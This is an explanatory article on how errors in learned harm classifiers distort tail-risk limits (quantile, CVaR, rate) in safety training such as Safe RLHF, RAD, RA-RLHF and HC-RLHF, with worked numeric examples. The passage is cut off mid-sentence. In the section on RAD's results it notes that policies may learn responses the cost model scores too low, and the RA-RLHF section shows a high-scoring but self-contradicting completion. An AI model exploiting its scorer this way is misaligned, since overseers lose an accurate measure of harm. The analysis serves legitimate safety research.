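# How errors in learned harm classifiers distort tail-risk constraints during training

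## What a tail limit on harm scores is

A tail limit is a constraint that developers place on a language model's most harmful responses during training. It can cap, for example, the level of harm that only 1% of responses exceed, or the mean harm within that worst 1%, whereas an ordinary limit caps the average harm over all responses. People cannot read every response during training, so developers use a second model, the harm classifier, to give each response a numerical harm score, and they apply the limit to these scores. Training therefore limits the tail of the scores, but because the classifier makes mistakes, the tail of the true harm, as careful and trusted labelling would measure it, may be much higher or lower.

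Suppose a developer samples 10,000 responses, scores them for severity from 0 to 10, and requires the worst 100 to average at most 4. The classifier's 100 highest scores average 3, so the model passes. But 100 of its other responses give usable instructions for serious crimes in innocent-sounding words. The classifier scored these at 1, but trusted labellers would score them at 9, so the true average for the worst 100 is 9. A second model never writes anything that labellers would score above 2. It refuses dangerous requests in strong language, and because of that language the classifier scores 100 of the refusals at 8. This model fails, and further training will push it away from good refusals.

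Real cost models make the second kind of mistake. In *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025) tested a widely used harm classifier on a reply that declined to help someone extract information from government databases and called social engineering dangerous and unethical. The classifier rated this reply as unsafe, with a score of 0.70. It gave a score of 0.80 to a reply that told a novelist's character to call a locksmith.

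### Reward, cost and the multiplier

The classifier in that test comes from *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023), which set out the constrained form of training that later tail-limiting methods build on. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare responses, a model learns to predict their preferences, and its predictions guide the training of the policy. The policy is the language model being trained, treated as a distribution over responses to each prompt.

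Dai and colleagues had crowdworkers rank pairs of responses to the same prompt, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. The crowdworkers also marked each response safe if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories, and unsafe otherwise. The researchers trained a reward model R on the helpfulness rankings, fitting it so that the probability of people preferring response y to response y′ equals σ(R(x, y) − R(x, y′)), where x is the prompt and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. They trained a cost model C on the harmfulness rankings in the same way, with an extra term in the loss that pushes the scores of unsafe responses above zero and those of safe responses below it. The cost model is this method's harm classifier, and its output is the harm score.

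In the reinforcement learning phase the policy writes responses to sampled prompts, both models score them, and the algorithm shifts the policy's parameters so that responses with high reward and low cost become more probable. Dai and colleagues first wrote the safety requirement as C(x, y) ≤ 0 for every response. Reinforcement learning offers no straightforward way to guarantee that, so they relaxed it to an average:

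maximize E[R(x, y)] subject to E[C(x, y)] ≤ d

Here E is the average over prompts and the policy's responses, and d is the limit. In the original, d has the opposite sign. The limit was 0 in the first of three training rounds and −3 in the other two.

To solve the constrained problem, they folded the limit into the objective with a multiplier λ, an adjustable weight that is never negative:

E[R(x, y)] − λ (E[C(x, y)] − d)

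Training alternates between improving the policy for the current λ and updating λ itself. The update adds αλ(Ĉ − d) to the logarithm of λ, where α is a small step size, Ĉ is a moving average of recent cost scores, and d is the limit. In the second round, λ started at 0.5 and α was 0.04. If the moving average is −1 and the limit is −3, the violation is 2, so the logarithm grows by 0.04 and λ rises to about 0.52. λ keeps rising while the violation lasts and falls once the average drops below the limit.

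*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) describes the multiplier λ as a shadow price for harmfulness. It proves that, with fixed reward and cost models and a penalty on drifting from the starting model, the expected cost of the best policy never rises as λ rises. When the best λ is above zero, the expected cost equals the limit. Cost here means the cost model's score, so a harmless response scored 5 raises λ as much as a harmful one scored 5, and a harmful response wrongly scored −5 lowers it.

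Even so, the scores carry a good deal of information. By the crowdworkers' own labels, the share of harmful responses on Dai and colleagues' evaluation prompts fell from 53.08% before training to 2.45% after the third round. These figures don't measure how severe the remaining harmful responses were, and a limit on the average score does little to control severity. If 90% of responses score −5 and 10% score +15, the average is −3, so the policy satisfies the limit used in the later rounds even though a tenth of its responses are far into the unsafe range. *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) constrains the distribution of harm scores instead of the average because an acceptable average can conceal rare but severe harms. A tail limit is stricter than a limit on the average and more attainable than a guarantee for every response, which are the two formulations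 in Dai and colleagues.

### Quantile, CVaR and rate

Let X be the harm of a response drawn at random, and let τ be a level close to 1, such as 0.99. Three kinds of tail limit are in use.

The upper quantile at level τ is the smallest value z for which P(X ≤ z) ≥ τ. At most a fraction 1 − τ of responses score above it. In finance, this quantile is called value-at-risk (VaR).

Conditional value-at-risk, or CVaR, is the average of X within the worst share 1 − τ of responses. Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999), in *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk*, showed that one can compute it without finding the quantile first, by minimizing over a single number η:

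CVaR = min over η of { η + E[(X − η)₊] / (1 − τ) }

The term (X − η)₊ is the amount by which X exceeds η, or zero if it does not.

A rate limit fixes a severity h and requires P(X > h) to stay below a small threshold. When true harm is binary, this caps the proportion of harmful responses.

Two invented policies with twenty responses each show how these measures behave. The level is τ = 0.9, so the tail is each policy's two worst responses.

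| | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Severities | ten 1s, eight 2s, two 3s | eight 0s, seven 1s, three 2s, one 9, one 10 |
| Mean | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Upper quantile (τ = 0.9) | 2 | 2 |
| CVaR (worst 10%) | 3 | 9.5 |
| Rate above severity 5 | 0% | 10% |

The two policies have the same mean score, so a limit on the mean cannot separate them. A limit on the quantile at this level cannot either, because eighteen of each policy's twenty responses score 2 or below. The CVaR is the first measure listed that differs between them, because policy B's two worst responses score much higher than policy A's.

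For policy B, with twenty responses and a 10% tail, the expression is η plus half the sum of all excesses over η. It equals 11 at η = 1, falls to 9.5 at η = 2, stays there until η = 9, and rises to 10 at η = 10. The minimum, 9.5, is the CVaR, and the smallest η that attains it, 2, is the quantile. The minimum occurs there because raising η by a small step adds that step to the first term and subtracts the step multiplied by P(X > η)/(1 − τ) from the second, and the two changes cancel when the share of responses above η is exactly 1 − τ. The formula is useful for training because it turns a statement about ranked responses into an ordinary average of per-response penalties.

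When the tail does not contain a whole number of responses, one response counts only partially (Sarykalin, Serraino and Uryasev, 2008, *Value-at-Risk vs. Conditional Value-at-Risk in Risk Management and Optimization*). The worst 12.5% of twenty responses is two and a half responses, so policy B's CVaR at that level is (10 + 9 + 0.5 × 2) / 2.5 = 8.

Sarykalin and colleagues also explain that requiring at most a share 1 − τ of responses to exceed severity h is the same as requiring the quantile at level τ to be at most h. Policy B passes a rule that allows 10% of responses above 5 but fails one that allows 5%, because its quantile at level 0.95 is 9. Neither the rate nor the quantile reflects how severe the responses beyond its cutoff are. If policy B's 10 were replaced with 1,000, both would stay the same, but the CVaR would rise from 9.5 to 504.5. The CVaR is never below the quantile at the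 same level, so a cap on the CVaR also caps the quantile, but not the reverse.

Which of these properties is better depends on how far one trusts the extreme values. Sarykalin and colleagues recommend CVaR where the tail is modelled well and warn that it can be quite misleading where it is not. They were writing about financial losses, but the warning also applies to harm scores, because a single absurdly high score can dominate a CVaR while barely changing a quantile.

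Among trained language models, too, the one with the lower tail cost can have the higher average cost. In *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, Chittepu and colleagues trained one version of a 3-billion-parameter model with a constraint that, like CVaR, put all its weight on the upper quantiles of cost. This version had a lower tail and a higher average than a model trained with a limit on average cost. Both comparisons used cost-model scores.

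### True tail, score tail and batch estimate

If the developer caps the CVaR of policies A and B at 4, policy A passes with a true CVaR of 3 and policy B fails with 9.5. But suppose the classifier scores one of policy A's 1s as a 10, and policy B's 9 and 10 as 0. The CVaR of the scores is then (10 + 3)/2 = 6.5 for policy A and 2 for policy B, so policy A fails and policy B passes. Three errors in forty responses is an error rate of 7.5%. The cost models that Dai and colleagues trained in their second and third rounds correctly classified 84.54% and 85.88% of test responses as safe or unsafe, so their error rates were about twice as high. A 1% tail is small compared with a 14% error rate, so overall accuracy reveals very little about the tail without knowing which responses the classifier gets wrong.

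Write H for true harm, S for the harm score, and T for whichever tail measure the limit uses. Three quantities then need separate names. T(H) is the tail of true harm, the thing people care about. T(S) is the tail of the scores over everything the policy could write. The third, T̂(S), is the estimate of T(S) from a finite batch, and it is the only one that a training run computes. The distance from the last to the first splits into two parts:

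T̂(S) − T(H) = [T̂(S) − T(S)] + [T(S) − T(H)]

The first bracket is sampling error, the second measurement error. (The second is a meaningful difference only if scores and true harm share a scale. The cost scores of Safe RLHF have a zero point but no unit of severity, so a limit of −3 corresponds to no particular amount of harm.)

Sampling error can be severe in tails. Dai and colleagues trained with 16 prompts per device and two responses to each, or 32 responses, from which they needed only an average. About 72% of such batches would contain no response from the worst 1%, since 0.99 to the power of 32 is roughly 0.72, and the estimated CVaR at that level would just be the largest score in the batch. Small batches also understate the CVaR of the scores on average, because η is chosen to minimize the estimate on each batch, and the average of many such minima cannot exceed the minimum of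 the average. These errors shrink as the batch grows, with a hundred times as many responses cutting the typical sampling error to about a tenth.

Scoring more responses does not remove measurement error. In the opening example, the first model's highest scores average 3, while its worst responses average 9. If the developer scored ten million responses instead of 10,000, the estimate would become more precise but stay near 3. This problem is well known in epidemiology. *Exposure variables in veterinary epidemiology* warns that large datasets can yield a "very precise, but biased estimate", and the simulations in *Examining the robustness of observational associations to model, measurement and sampling uncertainty* showed that measurement error still mattered in large samples. Both works deal with associations between variables, so their reasoning applies to harm scores but the size of the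 effect may not.

Malnutrition surveys are a closer analogy, because they estimate the share of a population that falls beyond a cut-off, which is what a rate limit caps. *The Effect of Random Error on Diagnostic Accuracy* reports that survey guidelines mostly treat random errors as harmless, on the assumption that readings that are too high and too low cancel out. They do cancel out in an average, but not necessarily in a tail, as policy A shows. If the classifier still scores one of the 1s as a 10 but scores the other nine 1s as 0, the errors sum to zero and the mean score is 1.6, which is correct, but the CVaR of the scores is still 6.5 against a true 3. Computing a tail means selecting the highest scores, and a response with a large positive error is likely to be among them.

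Experiments on tail limits rarely measure T(H). For their main results in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, Chittepu and colleagues computed quantiles from cost-model scores and used the same cost model to determine the share of safe responses. They also used a separate judge, GPT-4o-mini, to choose the less harmful of two responses on other prompts. Such comparisons can show that one model is safer than another overall, but they don't give a quantile or CVaR of true harm. *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment (2025)* limits toxicity using machine scores and then evaluates the VaR and CVaR of human scores, but its test replaced the human annotator with Detoxify, an existing toxicity classifier. The machine scorer was a copy of Detoxify retrained on a deliberately biased sample. The experiment therefore measures the gap between two classifiers and treats the original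 Detoxify's errors as truth.

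## How training methods limit the upper tail of scores

*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu et al.) presents a method called Risk-sensitive Alignment via Dominance (RAD). RAD keeps the reward model, cost model and multiplier of Safe RLHF, but compares the policy's distribution of cost scores with that of a reference policy, the same language model before reinforcement learning. The policy must score lower than the reference by a set margin, and the developer chooses which part of the distribution counts.

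In statistics, first-order stochastic dominance holds between two distributions when one is at least as high as the other at every quantile. Many pairs of policies fail this test in both directions, because each is better at some quantiles and worse at others. RAD therefore measures how far the policy's quantiles lie below the reference's. Write Q(u) for the policy's score quantile at level u and Q_ref(u) for the reference's. The constraint is

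∫ w(u) (Q_ref(u) − Q(u))₊ du ≥ κ

where u runs from 0 to 1, the weights w(u) integrate to 1, and κ is the required margin. The subscript plus again means that negative values count as zero.

### One round of RAD training

The policy writes two responses to each prompt, and the cost model scores them. These scores are the only information about harm that the method uses, and every later step treats them as the harm itself. RAD pools the scores from all GPUs and computes their empirical quantiles at a fixed set of levels, and it does the same for responses from the reference policy. Chittepu and colleagues used two GPUs. If they kept Safe RLHF's 16 prompts per GPU, each pool held 64 scores, and the worst tenth of each pool was six or seven scores.

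Suppose the developer spreads the weight evenly over the worst tenth, and five of the chosen levels fall there. With invented scores:

| Level | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 5 | 6 | 8 | 11 | 15 |
| Policy | 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 9 |
| Gap | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |

The weighted gap is the mean of the last row, 4.2. Chittepu and colleagues set κ to 10, so this policy falls short by 5.8 and the multiplier λ rises.

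The policy update gives each response a total made up of its reward, a penalty for drifting from the reference, and a safety credit. For a response with score c, the safety credit is

λ Σᵢ gᵢ · 1(c ≤ qᵢ)

Here qᵢ is the policy's quantile at the i-th level, 1(c ≤ qᵢ) is 1 if the response scores no higher than that quantile and 0 otherwise, and gᵢ is how much the weighted gap grows when qᵢ falls by one unit. In the example, gᵢ is 1/5 at each of the five levels and zero elsewhere. A response scored 1 is below all five quantiles and receives λ. A response scored 5 is below only the top two and receives 2λ/5, and responses scored 12 and 40 both receive nothing. RAD then subtracts one total from the other for the two responses to each prompt, and makes the response with the higher total more probable.

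This subtraction cancels the safety credits whenever both responses to a prompt score below the worst tenth. At most a fifth of the prompts can therefore supply any safety signal, and the classifier's mistakes on the rest matter only if they move a response across that boundary. A harmful response that the classifier scores at 1 receives the full λ, just as a harmless one would.

Two approximations make the update computable. The first smooths the gap formula, whose gradient jumps where the two quantiles are equal. Chittepu and colleagues do this with optimal transport, a theory of the most efficient way to reshape one distribution into another. The second simplifies the expression for how a quantile moves when the policy changes. The exact expression divides by the density of scores at that quantile, which is unknown, so RAD drops the density. Chittepu and colleagues take this step from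 *Tilted Quantile Gradient Updates for Quantile-Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, which also adjusts its updates for uneven density, but RAD's derivation does not include that adjustment.

Dropping the density changes which score errors matter. In an exact CVaR gradient, a response in the tail loses credit in proportion to how far its score exceeds the 0.9 quantile, whereas in RAD's version it loses credit according to its rank. A response at the 0.95 quantile earns half the full credit whether its score is 6 or 600, so one extremely high score cannot dominate the policy update as it can dominate a CVaR estimate.

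The multiplier is more sensitive to classifier errors because it depends on the sizes of the gaps. If the classifier misreads the reference's 15 as a 60, the last gap becomes 51 and the weighted gap becomes 13.2. The policy then appears to satisfy the constraint, and λ starts to fall. Misreading the policy's own 9 as a 60 does less damage because it only removes a gap of 6, which lowers the weighted gap to 3.

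Because only positive gaps count, a policy can satisfy the constraint even when its CVaR is higher than the reference's. Suppose the policy's quantiles are lower than the reference's by 20, 20, 10 and 10 at the first four levels, but higher by 70 at the last. The weighted gap is 60/5 = 12, which satisfies the constraint, yet the policy's CVaR is 2 points higher. Chittepu and colleagues prove that the CVaR falls by at least κ if the policy is no worse than the reference at any quantile that carries weight. They report that the reverse gaps, where the policy is worse, typically approach zero near the end of training. Without the smoothing, though, gᵢ is zero at those quantiles, so the safety credit does nothing to lower them.

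All of these results concern the distribution of cost-model scores, and the constraint, the update and the proofs include no term for error in those scores. Comparing the policy with a reference removes constant error, since a classifier that adds 3 to every score leaves the gaps unchanged. But if the classifier overstates harm in the reference's style of answer and not in the policy's, part of the measured improvement is spurious. The drift penalty limits how far the policy can move, because training can exploit flaws in a learned reward, but it contains no estimate of the cost model's error.

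### Weights for the quantile and CVaR

CVaR at level α sets the weight w(u) to 1/(1 − α) for u above α and zero below. The quantile at level α puts all the weight on the single point u = α. That is impractical with a finite set of responses, so Chittepu and colleagues replaced the point with a bell curve of bandwidth 0.1. They set α to 0.9 for both, so their experiments limit the worst 10% of scores, not the worst 1%.

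They also tried five smoother weightings. The shares below are calculated from the formulas and the published settings. For the quantile, the calculation treats the bandwidth as a standard deviation and cuts the curve off at u = 1. Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function.

| Weighting | w(u) | Share on worst 10% | Share on worst 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 1 | 10% | 1% |
| Wang | proportional to Φ(Φ⁻¹(u) + 0.7) | 14% | 1% |
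| Linear | 2u | 19% | 2% |
| Power | 3u² | 27% | 3% |
| Exponential | 3e³ᵘ/(e³ − 1) | 27% | 3% |
| Quantile | bell curve around 0.9 | 41% | 3% |
| CVaR | 10 above 0.9, otherwise 0 | 100% | 10% |

Even the CVaR version gives the worst 1% of responses only a tenth of its weight. A developer who cares about that 1% would have to set α to 0.99, and a pool of 64 responses would then usually contain at most one from the tail.

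### RAD's results and the independent judge

Chittepu and colleagues obtained the reference policy by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-3B, an open model with 3 billion parameters, on instructions. They trained the reward and cost models on BeaverTails, a dataset in which annotators compared responses separately for helpfulness and harmfulness. They trained each RAD variant with three random seeds and compared it with Safe RLHF, which used the same reward and cost models.

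The Safe RLHF baseline had to lower its average score to −10. The reference averaged about 0, so this matches a κ of 10, but only for the uniform weighting. The CVaR variant has to lower only the worst tenth by 10 points. A difference between the two methods may therefore reflect how strict each limit is, as well as which part of the distribution it covers.

On the BeaverTails test prompts, the cost model rated 93% of Safe RLHF's responses safe and 55% of the reference's. GPT-4o-mini judged harmlessness on prompts from HarmBench, a collection of adversarial requests not used in training. The table gives means over the three seeds, with standard deviations for the safe share.

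| RAD variant | Rated safe by the cost model | HarmBench against Safe RLHF: wins / ties / losses |
|---|---|---|
| CVaR | 97% ± 0 | 28.6% / 46.5% / 24.9% |
| Exponential | 96% ± 1 | 28.0% / 52.2% / 19.9% |
| Power | 96% ± 1 | 30.4% / 48.9% / 20.7% |
| Wang | 96% ± 0 | 24.7% / 49.7% / 25.5% |
| Linear | 94% ± 3 | 34.2% / 37.0% / 28.9% |
| Uniform | 92% ± 5 | 38.0% / 22.2% / 39.8% |
| Quantile | 88% ± 10 | 39.6% / 28.6% / 31.8% |

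The CVaR variant improved on Safe RLHF in the worst tenth of the cost model's own scores by more than five times the standard deviation across seeds. The quantile and linear variants did not improve on Safe RLHF, even in the parts of the distribution they weighted. All three variants won less often than Safe RLHF on the reward model's measure of helpfulness.

The CVaR variant showed a clear gain under the cost model and nearly a draw under the independent judge, which is roughly what the cost model's result would predict. Suppose a judge compared the two models on the same prompts and could only tell safe responses from unsafe ones. RAD would win the prompts where only its response was safe and lose those where only the Safe RLHF response was safe. The difference between its win and loss rates would therefore equal the difference between the models' safe shares, 97 − 93 = 4 percentage points.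 On HarmBench, the difference between wins and losses was 3.7 points.

That match is partly luck. HarmBench prompts are meant to provoke harmful answers, so the shares of safe responses are probably different there, and GPT-4o-mini can also rate one of two safe responses above the other. The standard deviations across seeds, 7.8 points for wins and 6.6 for losses, are also larger than the 3.7-point difference. The HarmBench result therefore does not show whether the cost model measured the improvement correctly or exaggerated it.

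Three differences between the tests could each hide or create a disagreement. The cost model learned from BeaverTails comparisons and may be less accurate on adversarial prompts. Unlike GPT-4o-mini, it also supplied the training signal for both policies, so they may have learned to produce responses that it scores too low. Finally, a pairwise comparison ignores severity. Replacing instructions for a serious crime with a refusal counts as one win, and so does replacing a curt refusal with a kinder one. A large improvement in the worst responses could therefore produce only a few extra wins.

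The two rankings disagree about the quantile variant. The cost model rated it the least safe of the seven, but it won more HarmBench comparisons against Safe RLHF than it lost, and it beat the reference in 76.6% of comparisons, more than any other variant. Its results varied by about 10 points between seeds, so the disagreement could be noise. Scoring the HarmBench responses with the cost model and the BeaverTails responses with GPT-4o-mini would separate the effect of the prompts from that of the judge.

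### Training on the worst part of each batch

A more direct way to reduce CVaR is to train only on the worst responses. Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, made CVaR the objective rather than a constraint. Their method, RA-RLHF, uses a single reward that is low for toxic or negative text, so the harmful tail is the low end of the reward.

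Training starts with updates on the whole batch, because a policy trained only on failures would have no successful responses to learn from. After a set number of iterations, the algorithm begins to discard the highest-reward responses, removing more at a steady rate until only the worst share α remains. With a batch of 100 and α = 0.2, the update shrinks from 100 responses to 20. Chaudhary and colleagues tried values of α from 0.4 down to 0.2 on a task in which the model completes film reviews positively. The average reward rose from 1.57 to 1.76, while the model became slightly worse at predicting ordinary positive reviews.

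The reward comes from an existing scoring model, whose output the method treats as correct. Scoring errors have different effects here than in RAD. Once the batch has shrunk, a toxic response that mistakenly receives a high reward is left out of the update, so training neither discourages nor encourages it, whereas RAD would give it full safety credit. A harmless response that mistakenly receives a low reward takes one of the 20 places from a worse response.

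Chaudhary and colleagues tested GPT-2, a small early language model, on the most negative film-review prompts. The completions' average sentiment score rose from −1.16 after ordinary RLHF to −0.44 after RA-RLHF, with standard deviations of 0.37 and 0.51 over three seeds. Toxicity also fell in two similar tests. Automatic classifiers produced all of these scores. The tail in these tests is the set of hardest prompts, and the figures average over completions, so they can hide a rare terrible one.

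One of the published examples also shows that a continuation can score well even when it makes the review contradict itself. The prompt calls a film awful and its plot stupid, and breaks off at "The acting". The RA-RLHF model continued that the acting was fantastic and that the reviewer would watch the film over and over again. This continuation scored +0.69, while the one from ordinary RLHF scored −1.50.

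RA-RLHF needs a separate training run for each tail size. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) instead trains one policy that takes the risk level as an input, so a developer can adjust its caution after training. In *Beyond Expectations*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2025) propose Quantile-Guided Alignment, which lets the user specify the improvement wanted at one or more quantiles, possibly for several rewards at once. The method adds terms to the reward that enforce these quantile constraints. They report better quality in the targeted tails on conversation and coding tasks. The harm score is one of the rewards whose quantiles the user wants to move, and the abstract describes no model of its error.

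### Tail risk without a cost model

In *Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization via Risk-aware Stepwise Alignment*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) do not train a separate cost model. They use about 27,000 pairs of responses that people compared for helpfulness and for harmlessness. Training first makes the more helpful response in each pair more probable, then does the same for the more harmless one. The cost is only implicit in how far the second stage shifts the probabilities produced by the first.

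Human rankings therefore replace the harm score, and a wrong ranking enters the loss the same way a correct one does. Zhang and colleagues list "data noise", including disagreement between annotators, as one of three sources of risk in alignment. They address the other two, rare severe responses and drift from the original model.

Their CVaR also differs from ordinary CVaR because it is nested, meaning that it is applied again to the possible continuations at each token (a word or word fragment). Suppose two coin flips decide a response's harm, which is 10 if both come up heads and 0 otherwise. Ordinary CVaR over the worst half of outcomes is 5, because half of those outcomes have harm 10 and the rest have harm 0. Nested CVaR is calculated one flip at a time. If the first flip is heads, the worst half of the outcomes that follow has harm 10. Heads is also the worst half of the first flip,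 so nested CVaR is 10. If a single random choice produced the same 25% chance of harm, both measures would give 5.

The same distribution of harm can thus have different nested values, depending on when in the response the harm becomes likely. Harm scores for complete responses are therefore not enough to check a limit on nested CVaR. *Risk-aware Direct Preference Optimization under Nested Risk Measure* (2025), whose earlier method Zhang and colleagues use as a baseline, acknowledges this dependence on timing and the computational difficulty it causes.

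The practical version of the method uses a fixed, deliberately large multiplier for the safety stage, then averages the parameters of the safer and more helpful models. It never compares a tail estimate with a threshold. Zhang and colleagues report higher and less variable harmlessness scores than for the baselines, based on 83 adversarial prompts from the Safe RLHF project, with DeepSeek-R1, another language model, as the grader. But with one response per prompt, the worst 1% of the sample is less than one response, and each of the eight harm categories contains only about ten prompts. The results can show a general improvement, but they provide very little evidence about rare events.

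### A confidence bound on the average score

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues, 2025) addresses sampling error, which tail methods mostly ignore. Its method, HC-RLHF, limits the expected cost, as Safe RLHF does, but releases a model only if a statistical test supports the claim that the limit holds.

The developer first divides the prompts into a training set and a held-out set. Training uses a stricter constraint than the real one:

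mean score + K × standard deviation ≤ τ

Here τ is the limit and K is a factor that depends on the batch size, the size of the held-out set and the desired confidence. The trained model then answers the held-out prompts, and the cost model scores the m responses. With s for the standard deviation of those scores and t for the appropriate quantile of Student's t distribution, the model passes if

mean score + t × s/√m ≤ τ

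If it fails, the algorithm returns "No Solution Found", and the developer may fall back on the original model.

This test can pass a model with a dangerous tail. The earlier example policy, which scores −5 on 90% of responses and +15 on the other 10%, has a mean of −3 and a standard deviation of 6. With 4,000 held-out responses and 90% confidence, the upper bound is −3 + 1.28 × 6/√4000, or about −2.88, which is well below a limit of 0. The training constraint is stricter for this policy. With a batch of 64 and the published settings, K is about 0.69 and the left side is about 1.1, which is above 0. The standard deviation term therefore discourages extreme scores during training, though it penalizes unusually low scores as well as high ones. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* describes Prompt Risk Control, a method by Zollo and colleagues that places upper bounds on CVaR,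 but this method selects safer prompts and does not change the model's parameters.

In 30 trials with a small model and an allowed failure rate of 10%, HC-RLHF never returned a model that broke the limit. If the true failure rate were 10%, 30 successes in a row would occur about 4% of the time, so this result supports the guarantee. In single runs with a larger model, both HC-RLHF and Safe RLHF met limits of 0, −4 and −7, but only HC-RLHF met −9 and −12. All of these experiments used the cost model to check whether a limit held. GPT-4, used as an outside judge on 100 test prompts, rated HC-RLHF's response more harmless in 46 cases and Safe RLHF's in 29.

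The HC-RLHF theorem guarantees that the probability of returning a model with an expected cost above τ is at most δ, a failure rate that the developer chooses. The theorem assumes that the held-out prompts are drawn independently from one distribution and that the sample mean is normally distributed, which is approximately true for large samples. If scores are bounded, Hoeffding's inequality can replace the normality assumption. The theorem also assumes that users will send the same mix of prompts after release, and Chittepu and colleagues warn that new phrasings or adversarial users could weaken the guarantee.

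The guarantee is also conditional on the cost model, because the theorem defines expected cost as the average of that model's scores. Even the zero point of those scores is uncertain, because HC-RLHF omits the loss term that Safe RLHF uses to separate safe from unsafe responses at zero. The remaining loss depends only on the difference between the scores of two responses to the same prompt. Adding 5 to every score for one prompt and subtracting 5 from every score for another would not change the loss. The annotators' comparisons therefore do not determine which scores should count as safe, or how scores for different prompts compare.

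Suppose the worst tenth of the example policy's responses had trusted labels of +50 on the same scale, instead of +15. The true mean would be 0.5, above the limit of 0, but the test would still give an upper bound of −2.88.

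## How harm classifiers err

*BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes how more than 70 crowdworkers produced the labels behind RAD's cost model. They labelled each response safe or unsafe, as in Safe RLHF, then ranked the responses to each prompt by harmlessness, placing every safe response above every unsafe one. The cost model was trained on these labels to score any response, and a threshold at zero separates safe from unsafe. Errors can enter at each of these steps.

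### From labels to flags

Annotators often disagree. In the larger release of BeaverTails, which has about three annotations per response, crowdworkers agreed on the safety label 81.68% of the time and on the harmlessness ranking 60.91% of the time. Random guessing would give 50% agreement when ranking a pair.

These figures put a ceiling on any classifier's accuracy. If a share p of crowdworkers favours the majority's ranking of two responses, two crowdworkers picked at random agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², which equals 0.609 when p is about 0.73. Even a classifier that always gave the majority's ranking would match a single crowdworker only about 73% of the time, and less if some pairs are harder to rank than others. The same calculation gives a ceiling of 90% for the safety label.

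Annotators can also agree with each other and still apply a different standard from the developer's. In *Iris Content Guard*, Ovalle, Proud and colleagues (2026) had two language models judge 3,021 BeaverTails responses by the safety policy of a newer classifier. Both models rejected the original label for 675 responses, including 613 of the 1,733 (35%) that crowdworkers had marked harmful. If a cost model reproduced the BeaverTails labels perfectly, about a third of its flags would therefore be false alarms under the newer policy.

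Many newer datasets take their labels from language models, which also disagree. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) reports that pairs of language models gave conflicting labels to 10–20% of BeaverTails items. In *BabelSafe* (2026), a benchmark with 13 language settings, individual human annotators agreed with the model-written labels for 88.1% of plain queries but only 72.6% of responses. The majority of ten annotators matched the label for 82.7% of responses, so much of the disagreement came from differences between individual annotators. Ovalle and colleagues found that a jury of language models agreed with the majority of three people on 88% of requests and 83% of responses. In both studies, responses were harder to label than requests, and responses are what a tail limit covers.

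A high agreement rate on graded labels can overstate how consistently people apply the stricter grades. In *Guarding with Judgment* (2026), which deals with text and images, two people labeled 27,819 items as allow, warn, review or refuse, and agreed on 85.51% of them. Almost two thirds of those agreements were on "allow", the mildest label.

Training on many labels averages out isolated labeling errors, but it preserves the errors that annotators share. It also adds new errors when the harmful responses in the training data happen to share another feature, such as a keyword.

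Pandit and colleagues argue that the loss function creates further errors. Five responses to a prompt supply ten ranked pairs but only five safety labels, so the ranking could push a safe response's score above the threshold of zero because the other responses are safer. In the loss that Dai and colleagues published, however, each pair includes the safety labels of both responses, so ten pairs supply twenty label terms. If all five responses are safe, the loss can approach zero when the scores are widely spaced and all far below the threshold. A safe response should score above the threshold only when the model cannot adjust each score separately, for example because a very similar response is labeled unsafe.

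A classifier trained on yes-or-no labels, such as Iris Content Guard or the cost model that Pandit and colleagues propose, outputs something like the probability that a response breaks the policy, rather than the severity of the violation. An obvious insult might score 0.99 and a possible bomb recipe 0.5, although the recipe would be far worse. A tail limit on such scores therefore restrains the clearest violations, which may be minor.

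Finally, a threshold turns the number into a flag. The developers of *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026), for instance, set it at 0.5 for prompts and 0.8 for responses. Moving the threshold trades one error for another. Qwen3Guard, a classifier from Alibaba, sorts content into safe, controversial and unsafe. When Ovalle and colleagues counted its controversial responses as harmful, false alarms rose from 1.7% to 6.4% of safe responses, while missed harm fell from about 50% to 29% of harmful ones. (The shares of missed harm are calculated from the published accuracy figures.)

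### Four forms of error

When true harm H is yes or no and the classifier outputs a flag F, the error is misclassification. Two numbers describe it:

sensitivity = P(F = 1 | H = 1)  and  specificity = P(F = 0 | H = 0)

Suppose trusted labellers find 100 harmful responses in a sample of 500, and the classifier flags 80 of them along with 20 of the 400 harmless ones. Its sensitivity is 0.8 and its specificity is 0.95. The Youden index J, which is their sum minus 1, is 0.75. It would be zero if the flags carried no information about harm. A developer needs trusted labels for both flagged and unflagged responses to estimate these numbers, because the harmful responses the classifier missed are among the unflagged ones.

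Graded scores can go wrong in two opposite ways. The first is independent noise, which econometricians call classical measurement error:

S = H + e

Here S is the harm score, and e averages zero and is unrelated to H. The other is best-guess error, a close relative of what statisticians call Berkson error:

H = S + u

Here u averages zero at every value of S. This happens when the score is the average true harm of all the responses that the classifier cannot tell apart. Four invented responses illustrate each kind:

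| | True severity | Score | Slope of severity on score | Slope of score on severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent noise | 2, 2, 6, 6 | 0, 4, 4, 8 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Best-guess error | 0, 4, 4, 8 | 2, 2, 6, 6 | 1 | 0.5 |

In the top row, noise adds 2 to some scores and subtracts 2 from others. In the bottom row, the classifier cannot distinguish a response of severity 0 from one of severity 4, so it gives both a 2. It gives both responses in the other pair a 6.

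The slopes come from fitting a straight line to trusted labels. With independent noise, the slope of severity on score is

Var(H) / (Var(H) + Var(e))

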